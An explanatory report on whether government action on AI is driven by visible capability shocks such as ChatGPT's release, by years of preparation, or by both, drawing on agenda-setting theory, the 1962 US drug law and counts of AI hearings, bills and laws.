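# Capability shocks and elapsed time as drivers of AI policy

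## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Official interest in artificial intelligence (AI) rose steeply in 2023. The number of witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Bills, executive orders and international summits multiplied over the same period. Governments had paid much less attention to warnings about AI in earlier years. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Stanford HAI calls the growth in witnesses "consistent with" generative AI tools (programs that produce text, images or code on request) coming into everyday use.

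The question is whether government action on AI is best explained by visible jumps in what the technology can do, by the passing of years in which officials can learn and prepare, or by some combination of the two. A rise in policymaking after an event may come from the event, from something else that happened around the same time, or from work that had been under way for years and was about to produce results anyway.

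### What ChatGPT was

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that users converse with by typing. OpenAI released it on a public web page as a free "research preview". Little of the technology was new. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow written instructions, and said it had used the same training methods for both, with slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to steer a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word) towards the replies people preferred. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's release.

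ChatGPT was new largely in who could use it. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its open web page with the traditional ways of releasing a model, which were technical papers and restricted access for programmers. OpenAI's staff seem not to have foreseen the result. According to a press account that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, many employees did not notice the launch, and the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. OpenAI's president reported a million within five days. By early 2023 the service had 100 million monthly users, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* nonetheless describes the launch as a carefully staged media event. The betting pool makes it hard to believe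 that OpenAI intended one, but the public reaction was certainly large enough. The paper's dataset contains 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the first two months alone, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries.

### Three views of what moves governments

On the *shock view*, capability shocks set off most AI policy activity. A capability shock is a sudden rise in what people see AI systems do, whether or not the underlying progress was sudden. Policy activity is anything governments visibly do about AI, from a speech or a hearing to a statute. The shock view would be hard to defend if most of that activity had started before any shock and kept roughly the same pace through it. Some activity fits that description. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) notes that some governments had made AI regulation a priority long before ChatGPT. The United States restricted China's access to the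 most advanced computing chips in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that American officials were "perhaps anticipating" ChatGPT, which seems unlikely given that people inside OpenAI did not anticipate its reception.

The *elapsed-time view* is that policy activity grows mainly with the years governments have had to learn, consult and draft. Legislators have to understand a technology before they can write sensible law about it, and that takes time. A long flat stretch followed by a leap would count against the view, because officials were also gaining time during the flat years. The number of congressional witnesses roughly follows this pattern, and Stanford HAI describes it as low and stable from 2020 to 2022. Hearings are a somewhat unfair test, though, because a committee can arrange one in weeks, whereas a large statute may take years.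 Slow accumulation should show most clearly in the kinds of policy that take longest to produce.

According to the *combined view*, years of work supply the proposals and the staff, and a shock determines when governments use them. This is the easiest of the three views to believe but also the hardest to disprove, because almost any sequence of events includes some earlier preparation and some trigger. A reasonable test is whether better-prepared governments get further than less-prepared ones after the same shock. If unprepared governments passed equally substantial rules equally fast, the earlier years would have contributed little, and the shock view alone would explain the result.

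*The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* (Goba, 2023), a news report from the eleventh week after the release, shows how hard it is to separate these views by anecdote. Goba interviewed members of the AI Caucus, a group of 32 members of Congress interested in the subject. "We've all been stunned by ChatGPT," said Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had gone back to school for a master's in machine learning. Several committees were planning hearings, which also fits the shock view. But Ted Lieu, a California Democrat working on a bill to create an expert commission on AI regulation, said that the next step would come "once we feel smart enough to know what we're talking about". Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, blamed much of the delay in regulating technology on lawmakers' technological illiteracy. Surprise got the subject onto the calendar, but the same people thought they still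 needed to learn before they legislated. The caucus also existed before the surprise, so at least a small group of members was already interested.

A further statistical difficulty is that AI improves as years pass, so a smooth rise in policy activity would fit the elapsed-time view and the view that governments respond to steady technical progress equally well. Separating the two requires periods in which one changes and the other does not, as well as a careful definition of "progress".

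### Progress, and who can see it

People who argue about AI policy often use "progress" to mean three different things: actual progress in what AI systems can do, the progress that laboratories can see through tests and their own use of the systems, and the progress that the public and officials can see.

The dates around ChatGPT show how far these can differ. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, reports that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI had therefore been testing a considerably stronger model for about three months when the public first tried ChatGPT. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-4*, reports that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. (The GPT-4 score is for the released version, which OpenAI had worked on for a further six months, so the August model may have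 done less well.) Outsiders saw the two advances later and closer together than OpenAI did. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, but the corresponding models had finished training in early 2022 and in August of that year.

Laboratories also have an incomplete view of what their systems can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) deals with internal deployment, the use of AI systems inside the company that built them. It suggests that companies may test these systems less thoroughly than the ones they release, and so may discover their abilities and safety faults only while using them. An ability can therefore exist for a while before anyone notices it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies can use their best internal systems to speed up AI research, so the products outsiders eventually see depend on earlier choices that no outsider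 could examine.

A capability shock concerns only what the public and officials see, so a jump in the underlying technology is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Visibility also depends on things other than ability. OpenAI released an image generator, DALL·E, to the public before ChatGPT, and it drew considerably less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues offer three likely reasons: text matters to a wider range of jobs than images do, people find machine-written text harder to tell from human work, and a partnership with Microsoft gave ChatGPT extra standing. They offer these reasons after the fact and do not test them against each other, but none of the reasons is that language models had improved faster than image models. If governments respond to what they can see, the rate of technical progress may be a poor guide to when they will act.

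### Four levels of response

"Governments acted", like "AI progressed", can mean several things. The weakest form of action is attention, such as speeches, hearings and questions to ministers. Proposals are bills, white papers and draft regulations. A binding rule is a law, regulation or order that an authority can enforce. Governance readiness is the rules, staff, knowledge and powers that a government has for dealing with advanced AI when it arrives. It is broader than the other three and harder to count.

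A rise at one level can leave the next almost unchanged. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that American state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14. In Britain, concern about catastrophic risks from AI grew between 2022 and 2024, while the government stayed hands-off. Its white paper of March 2023 acknowledged that developments such as ChatGPT might shift the balance, but put growth ahead of emerging risks. Governments can also revoke binding rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. The Trump administration revoked it in early 2025, so much of the order's gain in readiness did not last. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes the federal position since then as volatile and without a coherent national framework.

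A pair of surveys by Hatz and colleagues shows the gap between the lowest level and the highest. The researchers asked elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships the same questions in May and June 2022 (524 responses) and a year later (504 responses), before and after ChatGPT's release. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Opinions on specific policies, such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on companies' use of robots, showed no statistically significant change. Slightly more than half of the officials across both years said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI. The researchers conclude that greater attention had "not yet translated" into confidence or preparedness at the local level.

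A shock could well explain the rise in support for regulation, since an official can come to want rules after an evening with a chatbot. Learning which rules to want and finding staff who can apply them takes longer, and a product launch doesn't provide that knowledge or staff. The surveys cannot prove this. Each wave had different respondents, so we can't tell whether any individual changed their mind. Several other AI products, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and GPT-4, came out in the same year, and any of them could have contributed to the rise. The figure for feeling informed pools both years, so we also can't tell whether preparedness improved a little between them. The surveys covered local officials, and national ones may differ. Still, given these results, it is risky to assume that officials who support regulation are prepared to carry it out.

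A useful answer therefore has to specify which kind of visibility and which level of response it is about. The claim that "ChatGPT woke governments up" specifies neither. An answer could be, for example, that visible jumps determine when legislatures hold hearings, while years of drafting determine what ends up in the statutes. Evidence could show this claim to be false. Counts of activity over time can show whether activity rises after visible jumps, but not which feature of a jump mattered. Finding that out requires comparing events that differed in some respect, such as a new ability that caused no harm and a harmful incident that involved no new ability. The best way to learn what preparation contributes is to compare governments that faced the same event with different amounts of prior preparation.

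### Why the answer matters

Nobody knows when much more advanced AI will arrive, and part of the value of a later date depends on how governments would use the extra time. If years of warning drive policy, a later arrival means better preparation more or less automatically. Arguments about long timelines often assume this. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, an essay on when work on AI risk does most good, describes a long-timeline world in which the AI safety community has had 20 more years to improve its strategic understanding and accumulate resources. That description concerns researchers and their funders. On the shock view, it does not carry over to legislatures and ministries.

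If visible jumps in capability drive policy, officials could go a decade without one and end it about as well prepared as they began. Progress may still be fast during those quiet years. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that the link between rapid progress and politically powerful shocks is not very robust. Near-misses, such as a test that catches a dangerous model before release, seldom make national headlines. Jobs could disappear so gradually that no single month warrants a story. On the shock view, rapid progress without shocks is the worst combination, because governments would have nothing to prompt them to keep up.

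Leicht also doubts that a shock will produce the right response. He compares it to the Maginot Line, fortifications that France completed in the 1930s against a real German threat and that German forces went around in 1940. France had attention, money and a finished project, but was still not ready. On the combined view, the remedy is to have better plans ready before the shock, so the value of extra years depends on whether anyone uses them to draft proposals and train staff. If nobody does, the extra years are worth about as little as on the shock view.

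## Why does policy come in bursts?

Political scientists studied bursts of policymaking decades before ChatGPT, and four of their theories bear on the three views. Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and fades. John Kingdon explained how a proposal that has waited for years gets its chance, and Thomas Birkland studied which disasters change what legislators discuss. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why governments barely change most policies and then overhaul a few of them. All four theories came from research on the United States, mostly on domestic policy, so they may fit other countries less well.

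### How attention rises and fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, tried to explain why Americans had suddenly become so interested in the environment. Their attitudes had changed much faster than the environment itself. He concluded that public perception of most domestic crises reflects a regular cycle of growing interest and then boredom, more than it reflects any change in real conditions. He named this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

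1. *Pre-problem.* A bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but most of the public is not paying attention. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than they will be once people take notice.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events, or some other cause, make the public aware of the problem. Politicians come under pressure to claim that they can solve it quickly.
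3. *Realising the cost.* People gradually see that a solution would take a lot of money and would also require sacrifices from large groups who benefit from the way things are. Downs's example is the car, which causes smog and congestion but which millions of people want to keep driving.
4. *Gradual decline.* Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
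5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes from the period of enthusiasm mostly survive.

In this sequence, interest can fall even if the problem has not improved. Downs also thought attention would settle at a higher level than before, because a problem that has been through the cycle almost always gets more attention than one the public has never discovered. His example of a surviving institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency of the 1960s "War on Poverty" that was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a central issue. A successor agency replaced it in 1975 and closed in 1981.

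Downs expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, arose from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and had no intrinsically exciting qualities (or had lost them). AI arguably met the first two conditions in 2022, but it fits the third badly because companies keep releasing new systems that people find interesting. Public interest in AI may therefore fade more slowly than interest in smog did, or revive before it has fallen far.

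Downs was writing about the public, and governments might ignore a surge of public interest. Guy Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested this by comparing public concern about different issues with changes to the US government agencies that dealt with them. These changes peaked either in the period of greatest public concern or in the period immediately after. This is decent evidence that agencies tend to change when public attention surges or soon after, but it doesn't establish that public concern caused the changes, since the same events could have produced both.

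### How a proposal gets its chance

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) says more about what governments do once an issue has their attention. He interviewed people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport, and concluded that policymaking consists of three largely independent streams of activity. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when there is more than one way to think about the same problem.

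In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should address. They may notice a change in an indicator, such as the unemployment rate, or an event may force them to notice the condition. In the policy stream, specialists (civil servants, academics, congressional staff, lobbyists) draft, criticise and recombine proposals, often for years. Proposals tend to survive if they look workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who would have to approve them. Kingdon called the slow work of getting others used to an idea "softening up". The politics stream contains elections, changes of personnel, pressure from organised interests and the national mood.

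A policy window is a short period in which the three can come together. Some windows open on schedule, for example when a law comes up for renewal, and others open without warning. When one opens, people who have invested time and reputation in a proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, try to attach it to whatever problem is getting attention. Specialists have often worked out the solution well before that problem arises. A window can close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, because the event passes from the news, or because nobody has a workable proposal ready. This last reason is the main theoretical support for the combined view, because if drafting takes years and the window lasts for months, a government can't wait for the window before it starts drafting.

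Kingdon found that a disaster rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually has to reinforce an existing concern or occur alongside similar events that together suggest a pattern. If he is right, an AI capability shock should have the largest effect where some officials were already worried.

### Which disasters change the agenda

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for the push a problem needs when indicators alone don't draw enough attention to it. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland defined a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm, concentrates that harm in a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. The last condition matters because an agency or industry normally knows about a problem first and can decide how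 to present it. After a sudden public event, groups that want change can make their case before the defenders of existing policy have settled on theirs.

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster's effect on policy depended heavily on who was organised beforehand. After large earthquakes, a community of seismologists and engineers, with a federal research programme dating from 1977, pressed Congress for better building practice and more research. Hurricanes also did enormous damage but had no comparable group of advocates, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

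Bills on liability for oil spills had been stuck in Congress since the 1970s because shippers, oil companies, environmentalists and coastal states could not agree. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island fits this pattern less neatly. It was as sudden and as famous as the other events, but its physical harm was hard to see, and two organised camps fought over what it meant. A famous event therefore does not guarantee a new statute, especially when people can reasonably disagree about whether anything bad happened.

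ChatGPT's release only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials learned of it when the public did, but it did no concentrated harm to any place or group. Rauchfleisch and colleagues use a broader concept that also includes impressive feats and staged product launches, because they display what a technology might do. That extension seems reasonable for explaining attention. It is less clear whether Birkland's findings about legislation carry over, since they come from events with victims, wreckage and often someone to blame.

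### Many small changes and a few huge ones

The theories so far explain individual bursts. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones tried to explain the whole pattern, including the long periods when almost nothing happens. Their theory, *punctuated equilibrium*, takes its name from evolutionary biology and has three main parts.

The first explanation is limited attention. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that governments rarely lack information. Agencies, lobbyists, journalists and academics send policymakers far more than they can use, and policymakers struggle to decide what to act on. Legislatures cope by leaving most subjects to small communities of specialists, which often work with a very incomplete picture. The specialists who ran pesticide policy, for instance, long ignored environmental effects because their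 aim was to grow more food. This theory would explain why years of expert warnings about a technology have little effect, since policymakers can have the warnings and still be attending to other subjects.

Institutional friction is the effort it takes to change policy. Committees, both chambers of a legislature, a president and the courts may all have to agree, or at least not object. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) uses a model by John Padgett to show how this works in a budget process. Officials can make minor adjustments within their own agency, but major demands have to go up the hierarchy, where they compete for the attention of a cabinet secretary or the president. Officials therefore have little reason to enter that competition for a medium-sized change.

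Finally, ignored problems build up. Conditions keep changing while policy stays the same, so the gap between them grows. When the government does turn to the issue, it has to deal with years of accumulated mismatch as well as the latest development. A burst can also reinforce itself. Once a new way of seeing an issue weakens the authority of the officials who used to control it, other committees and agencies claim some of that control, and their involvement spreads the new view further. Such a burst can begin without any single dramatic event, when the accumulated pressure exceeds the resistance to change.

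If a government responded to each piece of information in proportion to its importance, each year's change in a policy would be the sum of many separate influences, and changes would tend to follow a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner point out that proportional response was an unstated assumption of incrementalism, the older theory that officials make small adjustments to last year's policy. With limited attention and friction, governments underreact to most signals, so tiny changes pile up in the centre of the distribution. They then overreact or catch up on a few, which produces more extreme changes than a bell curve would predict ("fat tails") and relatively few moderate ones.

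Budgets are the standard test because they provide comparable numbers over long periods. Baumgartner plotted annual changes in about sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008, almost 4,000 observations. Most fell in a tall central peak between a 5% cut and a 15% increase, but some increases were so large that he grouped all those above 150% together to keep the graph readable. A bell curve would put only about 11 of 4,000 observations more than three standard deviations from the average, and practically none more than five away.

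The same shape appears in total federal spending since 1791. Of 197 annual changes, three were cuts of more than 50% and five were increases of more than 150%, while most were small. Wars explain many of the extreme years. When war broke out in 1812, for example, spending rose from $134 million to $332 million in one year (in 2010 dollars). After several wars, spending settled at a higher level than before, much as Downs expected of attention. But wars can't be the whole explanation. Total spending was very stable after 1947, yet Baumgartner found as many large jumps in the detailed spending categories of that period as in total spending since 1791.

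Other research supports the pattern outside the United States. According to Baumgartner, *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues) found it to be common across Western countries. Baumgartner et al. (2009) compared institutions within the United States, Belgium and Denmark using kurtosis, which is higher when a distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails. In each country, institutions with higher decision-making costs had higher kurtosis. This is a problem for the elapsed-time view, which should best explain the policies that take longest to produce. Laws and budgets take longer than hearings, yet they come in sharper bursts. A defender could reply that drafting is gradual even when adoption is sudden, but that would concede most of the combined view.

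Workman (2024) notes that scholars disagree about whether L-kurtosis, a variant designed for comparison across institutions and countries, captures what the theory is about. The "law" in the title of the international study was a power law, a formula for how quickly changes become rarer as their size increases. Matthias Fatke, Christian Breunig and Jones himself later urged caution about power-law claims, as poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises. The basic finding looks safer than the exact formula. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) removed misleading series from US budget data and still found fat tails.

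Fat tails are also weaker evidence for the theory's mechanism than they first appear. Combining calm and volatile programmes would produce a sharp peak and fat tails even if the changes in each programme followed a bell curve. The budget studies establish that policy changes in bursts, but not, by themselves, that neglected problems or sudden attention caused the bursts.

Baumgartner's own account of what a large change requires is more useful for comparing the three views. He argues that significant change is unlikely while existing policy seems to work reasonably well or no widely accepted alternative exists. An event can discredit existing policy in a week, but an alternative usually takes longer to become widely accepted.

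### What a scandal added to three years of work

The American drug law of 1962 lets us compare a bill from before a scandal with the statute that came after it. In December 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry, mainly about prices. His staff produced evidence that companies sold some drugs for more than ten times what they cost to make. Witnesses also testified that many drugs did not do what their makers claimed. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked.

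In April 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that would have required proof of effectiveness, strengthened factory inspections and forced companies to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. The industry fought it, and even among other senators the patent provisions had little support. In June 1962 Senate aides, administration officials and industry lawyers met without Kefauver and agreed on a much weaker version, which he denounced on the Senate floor. He had gathered a great deal of evidence over two and a half years of hearings and drafting, but the bill no longer did most of what he wanted.

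Thalidomide changed Kefauver's prospects within weeks. The drug, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, had been on sale in West Germany since 1957. It caused severe limb defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, and the German manufacturer stopped selling it in November 1961. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, and the company that wanted to sell it there gave up in March 1962. On 15 July the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page. By most accounts, Kefauver's staff had told the paper about it.

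President Kennedy, who had already asked for drug legislation that spring, now pushed for a stronger bill. The Senate passed one unanimously in August, and Kennedy signed the final law on 10 October, less than three months after the front-page story.

The most important provision, which required companies to show "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, came from the earlier years of work. Thalidomide was a failure of safety, and existing law had been enough for Kelsey to keep it off the American market, so a Congress reacting only to the scandal would have had no obvious reason to demand proof of effectiveness. Kefauver had put that demand in his bill fifteen months before the story appeared. The groundwork inside the FDA began even earlier, as officials slowly changed their idea of what the agency should do, over more than a decade and against opposition.

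The scandal gave the bill the votes to pass, determined when it passed, and shaped some of its content. The company had given thalidomide tablets to more than a thousand American doctors, supposedly for research, and many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug. The new law tightened control of such trials and required researchers to obtain patients' consent, with exceptions. The scandal did not help the proposal for compulsory patent licensing, which was just as old and just as ready, because anger about a dangerous drug was useful in arguing about evidence but not about prices.

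Regulators could have known of the danger from November 1961, but Congress acted only after the American public found out in July 1962. Although the United States had largely escaped the disaster, the story dominated the news. Leicht's observation that near-misses seldom make national headlines may not hold when another country has suffered the harm and there are photographs of it.

Kennedy's earlier request suggests that Congress might have passed some kind of drug law even without thalidomide, so we cannot say how much of the final statute depended on it. But the law that this statute amended has a similar history. A drug bill had been before Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938.

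### The three views as formulas

The simple formulas below make the differences between the three views easier to test. Nobody has fitted these illustrative formulas to data, and the numbers in the example are invented. In each formula, *A(t)* is the amount of new policy activity in year *t*.

On the elapsed-time view, activity follows a rising line:

*A(t) = a + b × t*

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the amount that each additional year of learning and drafting adds.

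On the shock view, activity stays at a base level *a* until a shock at time *t₀*, jumps by *s*, and then decays:

*A(t) = a + s × (½)^((t − t₀)/h)*

The half-life *h* is the time it takes for half of the extra activity to disappear. With a half-life of six months, a quarter of the jump remains after one year and a sixteenth after two. If Downs is right, activity should settle somewhat above *a*, and a second shock would add a second jump.

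On the combined view, activity is a stock of ready proposals multiplied by attention:

*A(t) = P(t) × N(t)*

*P(t)* is the number of proposals that are ready to use. It grows as people draft new ones and falls as governments adopt proposals or let them go out of date. *N(t)* is attention, which we can treat as the share of ready proposals that a government adopts in a year. It has the same shape as the shock formula, a jump followed by a decay.

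Suppose one government has 20 proposals ready and another has 2, and each normally adopts 5% of its stock per year. The first adopts one proposal a year and the second adopts one every ten years. A shock then raises the rate to 50%, so the first government is adopting ten proposals a year and the second is adopting one. If the increase in the rate halves every six months, the rate falls to about 16% after a year. The first government is then adopting about three proposals a year, or fewer once we subtract those it has already used.

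Both governments speed up tenfold in this example, but one gains nine adoptions a year and the other gains less than one. A researcher who compared only percentage growth would conclude that preparation made no difference. The shock formula, by contrast, adds the same *s* to both governments regardless of what they had drafted beforehand. Comparisons between countries therefore need absolute numbers or, better, the content of the policies each country adopted.

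| View | Timing | Decay | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed-time | A gradual rise, with no break when AI visibly jumps | None, as long as officials keep working | Better-informed measures each year, with little connection to the latest event |
| Shock | Little activity before the jump, then a rise soon after it | A fall towards the old level unless another shock arrives | Measures aimed at what the event displayed, alike in prepared and unprepared governments |
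| Combined | Steady drafting before the jump, with adoption clustered after it | A fall as attention fades and the ready proposals run out | Measures that resemble earlier drafts, and more of them where more drafting took place |

The drug law fits the combined row best, although its consent rule belongs in the shock row. Of the three formulas, only the combined one predicts that a second shock soon after the first will produce less policy, because governments will have used their best proposals and had little time to write more.

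The decay column covers only *new* activity. A law remains in force after people lose interest in its subject, so a country's total stock of rules can keep growing while its hearings and bills decline. Different kinds of activity will also peak at different times. Even the 1962 law, for which a draft already existed, took nearly three months. If new AI statutes peak later than hearings, the delay alone is not evidence against the shock view.

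### Can anyone recognise a window before it closes?

Critics of these theories complain that a window is often identified only afterwards. If a law passes, scholars find some event that preceded it and conclude that a window was open. If no law passes, they can say that the window was closed or that nobody managed to use it. The theory then fits every outcome, so it explains little. The 1938 and 1962 drug laws are open to the same complaint because both are famous successes. We cannot learn from them how many bills stalled because no scandal occurred, or how many scandals led to no law because no bill was ready.

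The objection is strongest against Kingdon, who built his concepts from interviews and did not design them for prediction. Birkland's definition of potential focusing events is partly a reply to it. He defined them by features that anyone can check when the event happens, such as suddenness and harm, and then looked at what followed in each case. His approach can therefore find cases that count against the idea that disasters in general bring reform, such as hurricanes that led to little except relief. Baumgartner and Jones avoid the problem by studying every budget change over decades, not only the dramatic ones. Their results imply that large changes will keep occurring, but don't indicate when or in which area the next one will come.

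The reply is good enough to justify using the theories, provided that researchers measure attention separately from the policies it is supposed to explain. For AI, that means choosing the list of possible shocks by what the public could see at the time, and including quieter launches such as DALL·E. It also means checking when each provision was drafted, because ChatGPT can't have influenced the wording of a provision written before November 2022, though it may have helped it pass.

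## How much did policy activity rise after ChatGPT?

Nearly every count of AI policy activity rose in 2023. The counts differ on the size of the rise because each depends on what its compilers classed as an AI hearing, bill or law. Afterwards, congressional hearings fell from their peak, while state legislatures passed more AI laws every year.

### Hearings, bills and laws in the United States

Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2017, the first year of its series, and 102 in 2025, still far above the level before ChatGPT. Its chart shows a lower number for 2024 but doesn't label it; the chapter's breakdowns by subject and type of witness suggest roughly 70 to 80. The table compares this series with three other American ones. The 2023 and 2024 figures for regulations and state laws come from Stanford HAI's 2025 report, and the 2025 figures come from the 2026 edition.

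| Measure | Before ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | 18 (2022) | 131 | roughly 70–80 (estimate) | 102 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 (2022) | 181 | – | – |
| AI-related federal regulations | 1 (2016) | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| State laws that mention AI | fewer than 10 (2020) | 49 | 131 | 150 |

The regulations row is the easiest to misread because it counts executive orders that remove duties along with those that add them. One of the 58 entries for 2025 is President Trump's order telling agencies to suspend or rescind work that conflicted with his new policy. The total hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, even though federal policy reversed direction.

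The main difficulty in counting state AI laws is deciding which to include. Stanford HAI counted 49 in 2023, while Hatz and colleagues counted 14. Stanford HAI includes any enacted bill whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a long budget bill that mentions it once would qualify. Hatz and colleagues presumably used a stricter test. Neither count is wrong, but taking the first year from one source and the second from the other could give a very misleading growth rate.

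The early counts of state *bills* have the same problem. R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, put the increase in 2023 at 440%, to 191 bills, which implies about 35 in 2022. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, reported in early 2023 that at least 28 states were already considering AI bills or resolutions, compared with at least 17 in all of 2022. By 2024 the number was at least 40, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). However, *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) cites a US Chamber of Commerce tally in which every state already had AI legislation enacted or pending in 2021, so on that definition the number of states could not have risen after ChatGPT.

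The early bills of 2023 were also modest. Most of those LexisNexis found would have set up task forces, commissions or agencies, and only one, a Massachusetts bill whose sponsor had used ChatGPT to help write it, referred to ChatGPT by name. Task forces remained popular. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between 2023 and April 2025 and found that about 30% concerned task forces. Many legislators evidently thought they had to learn about AI before regulating it, but much of the organised learning seems to have started after the shock, which we would not expect on the elapsed-time view.

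### Did the same thing happen elsewhere?

The best evidence that the rise extended beyond the United States comes from Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*. They collected transcripts of speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly, and studied them using automated text analysis and close reading. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of concern about ethics and regulation. They describe the surge as "steep" in their abstract but give no figure there, and Suter and colleagues describe it as "considerable" in an earlier conference version.

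The four legislatures have different election calendars, party systems and interests in AI. American speakers emphasised defence, for example, while those in Singapore linked AI to innovation and the workforce. American domestic politics therefore cannot easily explain a simultaneous rise in all four. Worldwide influences other than ChatGPT may still have contributed. Switzerland's engagement remained limited even after the surge.

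Attention also seems to have lasted longer in other countries' debates than in congressional hearings. Stanford HAI found 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21%. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments and finds that attention to AI rose between 2023 and 2026. Its data start after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether attention jumped when it came out, but they are evidence that politicians' interest didn't quickly fade.

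The increase varied between legislatures. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, describes Sweden's parliament as relatively silent on AI and the European Union as doing most of the regulating. Swedish politicians may have been quiet only because they expected the EU to handle it.

The European Parliament discussed AI more after ChatGPT, but in much the same way. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German research institute CAIS, describes a study of parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 by Sandra Plümer and CAIS's Anne Goldmann. They found that the main narratives, including the belief that governments can manage AI through coordinated regulation, hardly changed after ChatGPT. This is compatible with Suter and colleagues' result, since people can repeat an old argument more often. It also fits the combined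 view well, because the Parliament already had a settled account of AI when the public started paying attention.

New national laws show the weakest sign of a surge. Stanford HAI counted 11 AI-related laws across the G20 in 2025. Its totals for individual members add up to 96 over the ten years from 2016, or nearly ten a year, so 2025 was about average. The count has serious limitations, though. It includes only one law for China, which often regulates AI through agency rules, and a narrow amendment counts the same as a law that reorganises a whole industry.

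### What officials and the public noticed

Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again a year later. Their surveys measure opinion, which usually changes before laws do. Support for AI regulation rose from 56% to 74%, with a much smaller increase among Democrats, from 75% to 84%, than among Republicans. Officials also became much more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. The share expecting the overall impact to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share expecting it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

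If each wave was a simple random sample of about 500 respondents, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points, so the 18-point rise in support for regulation is almost certainly not sampling noise. The rise could still partly reflect who chose to answer, since an official who ignored a survey about AI in 2022 might have been interested enough to reply in 2023. Two waves are also too few to show whether support was already rising before the first one.

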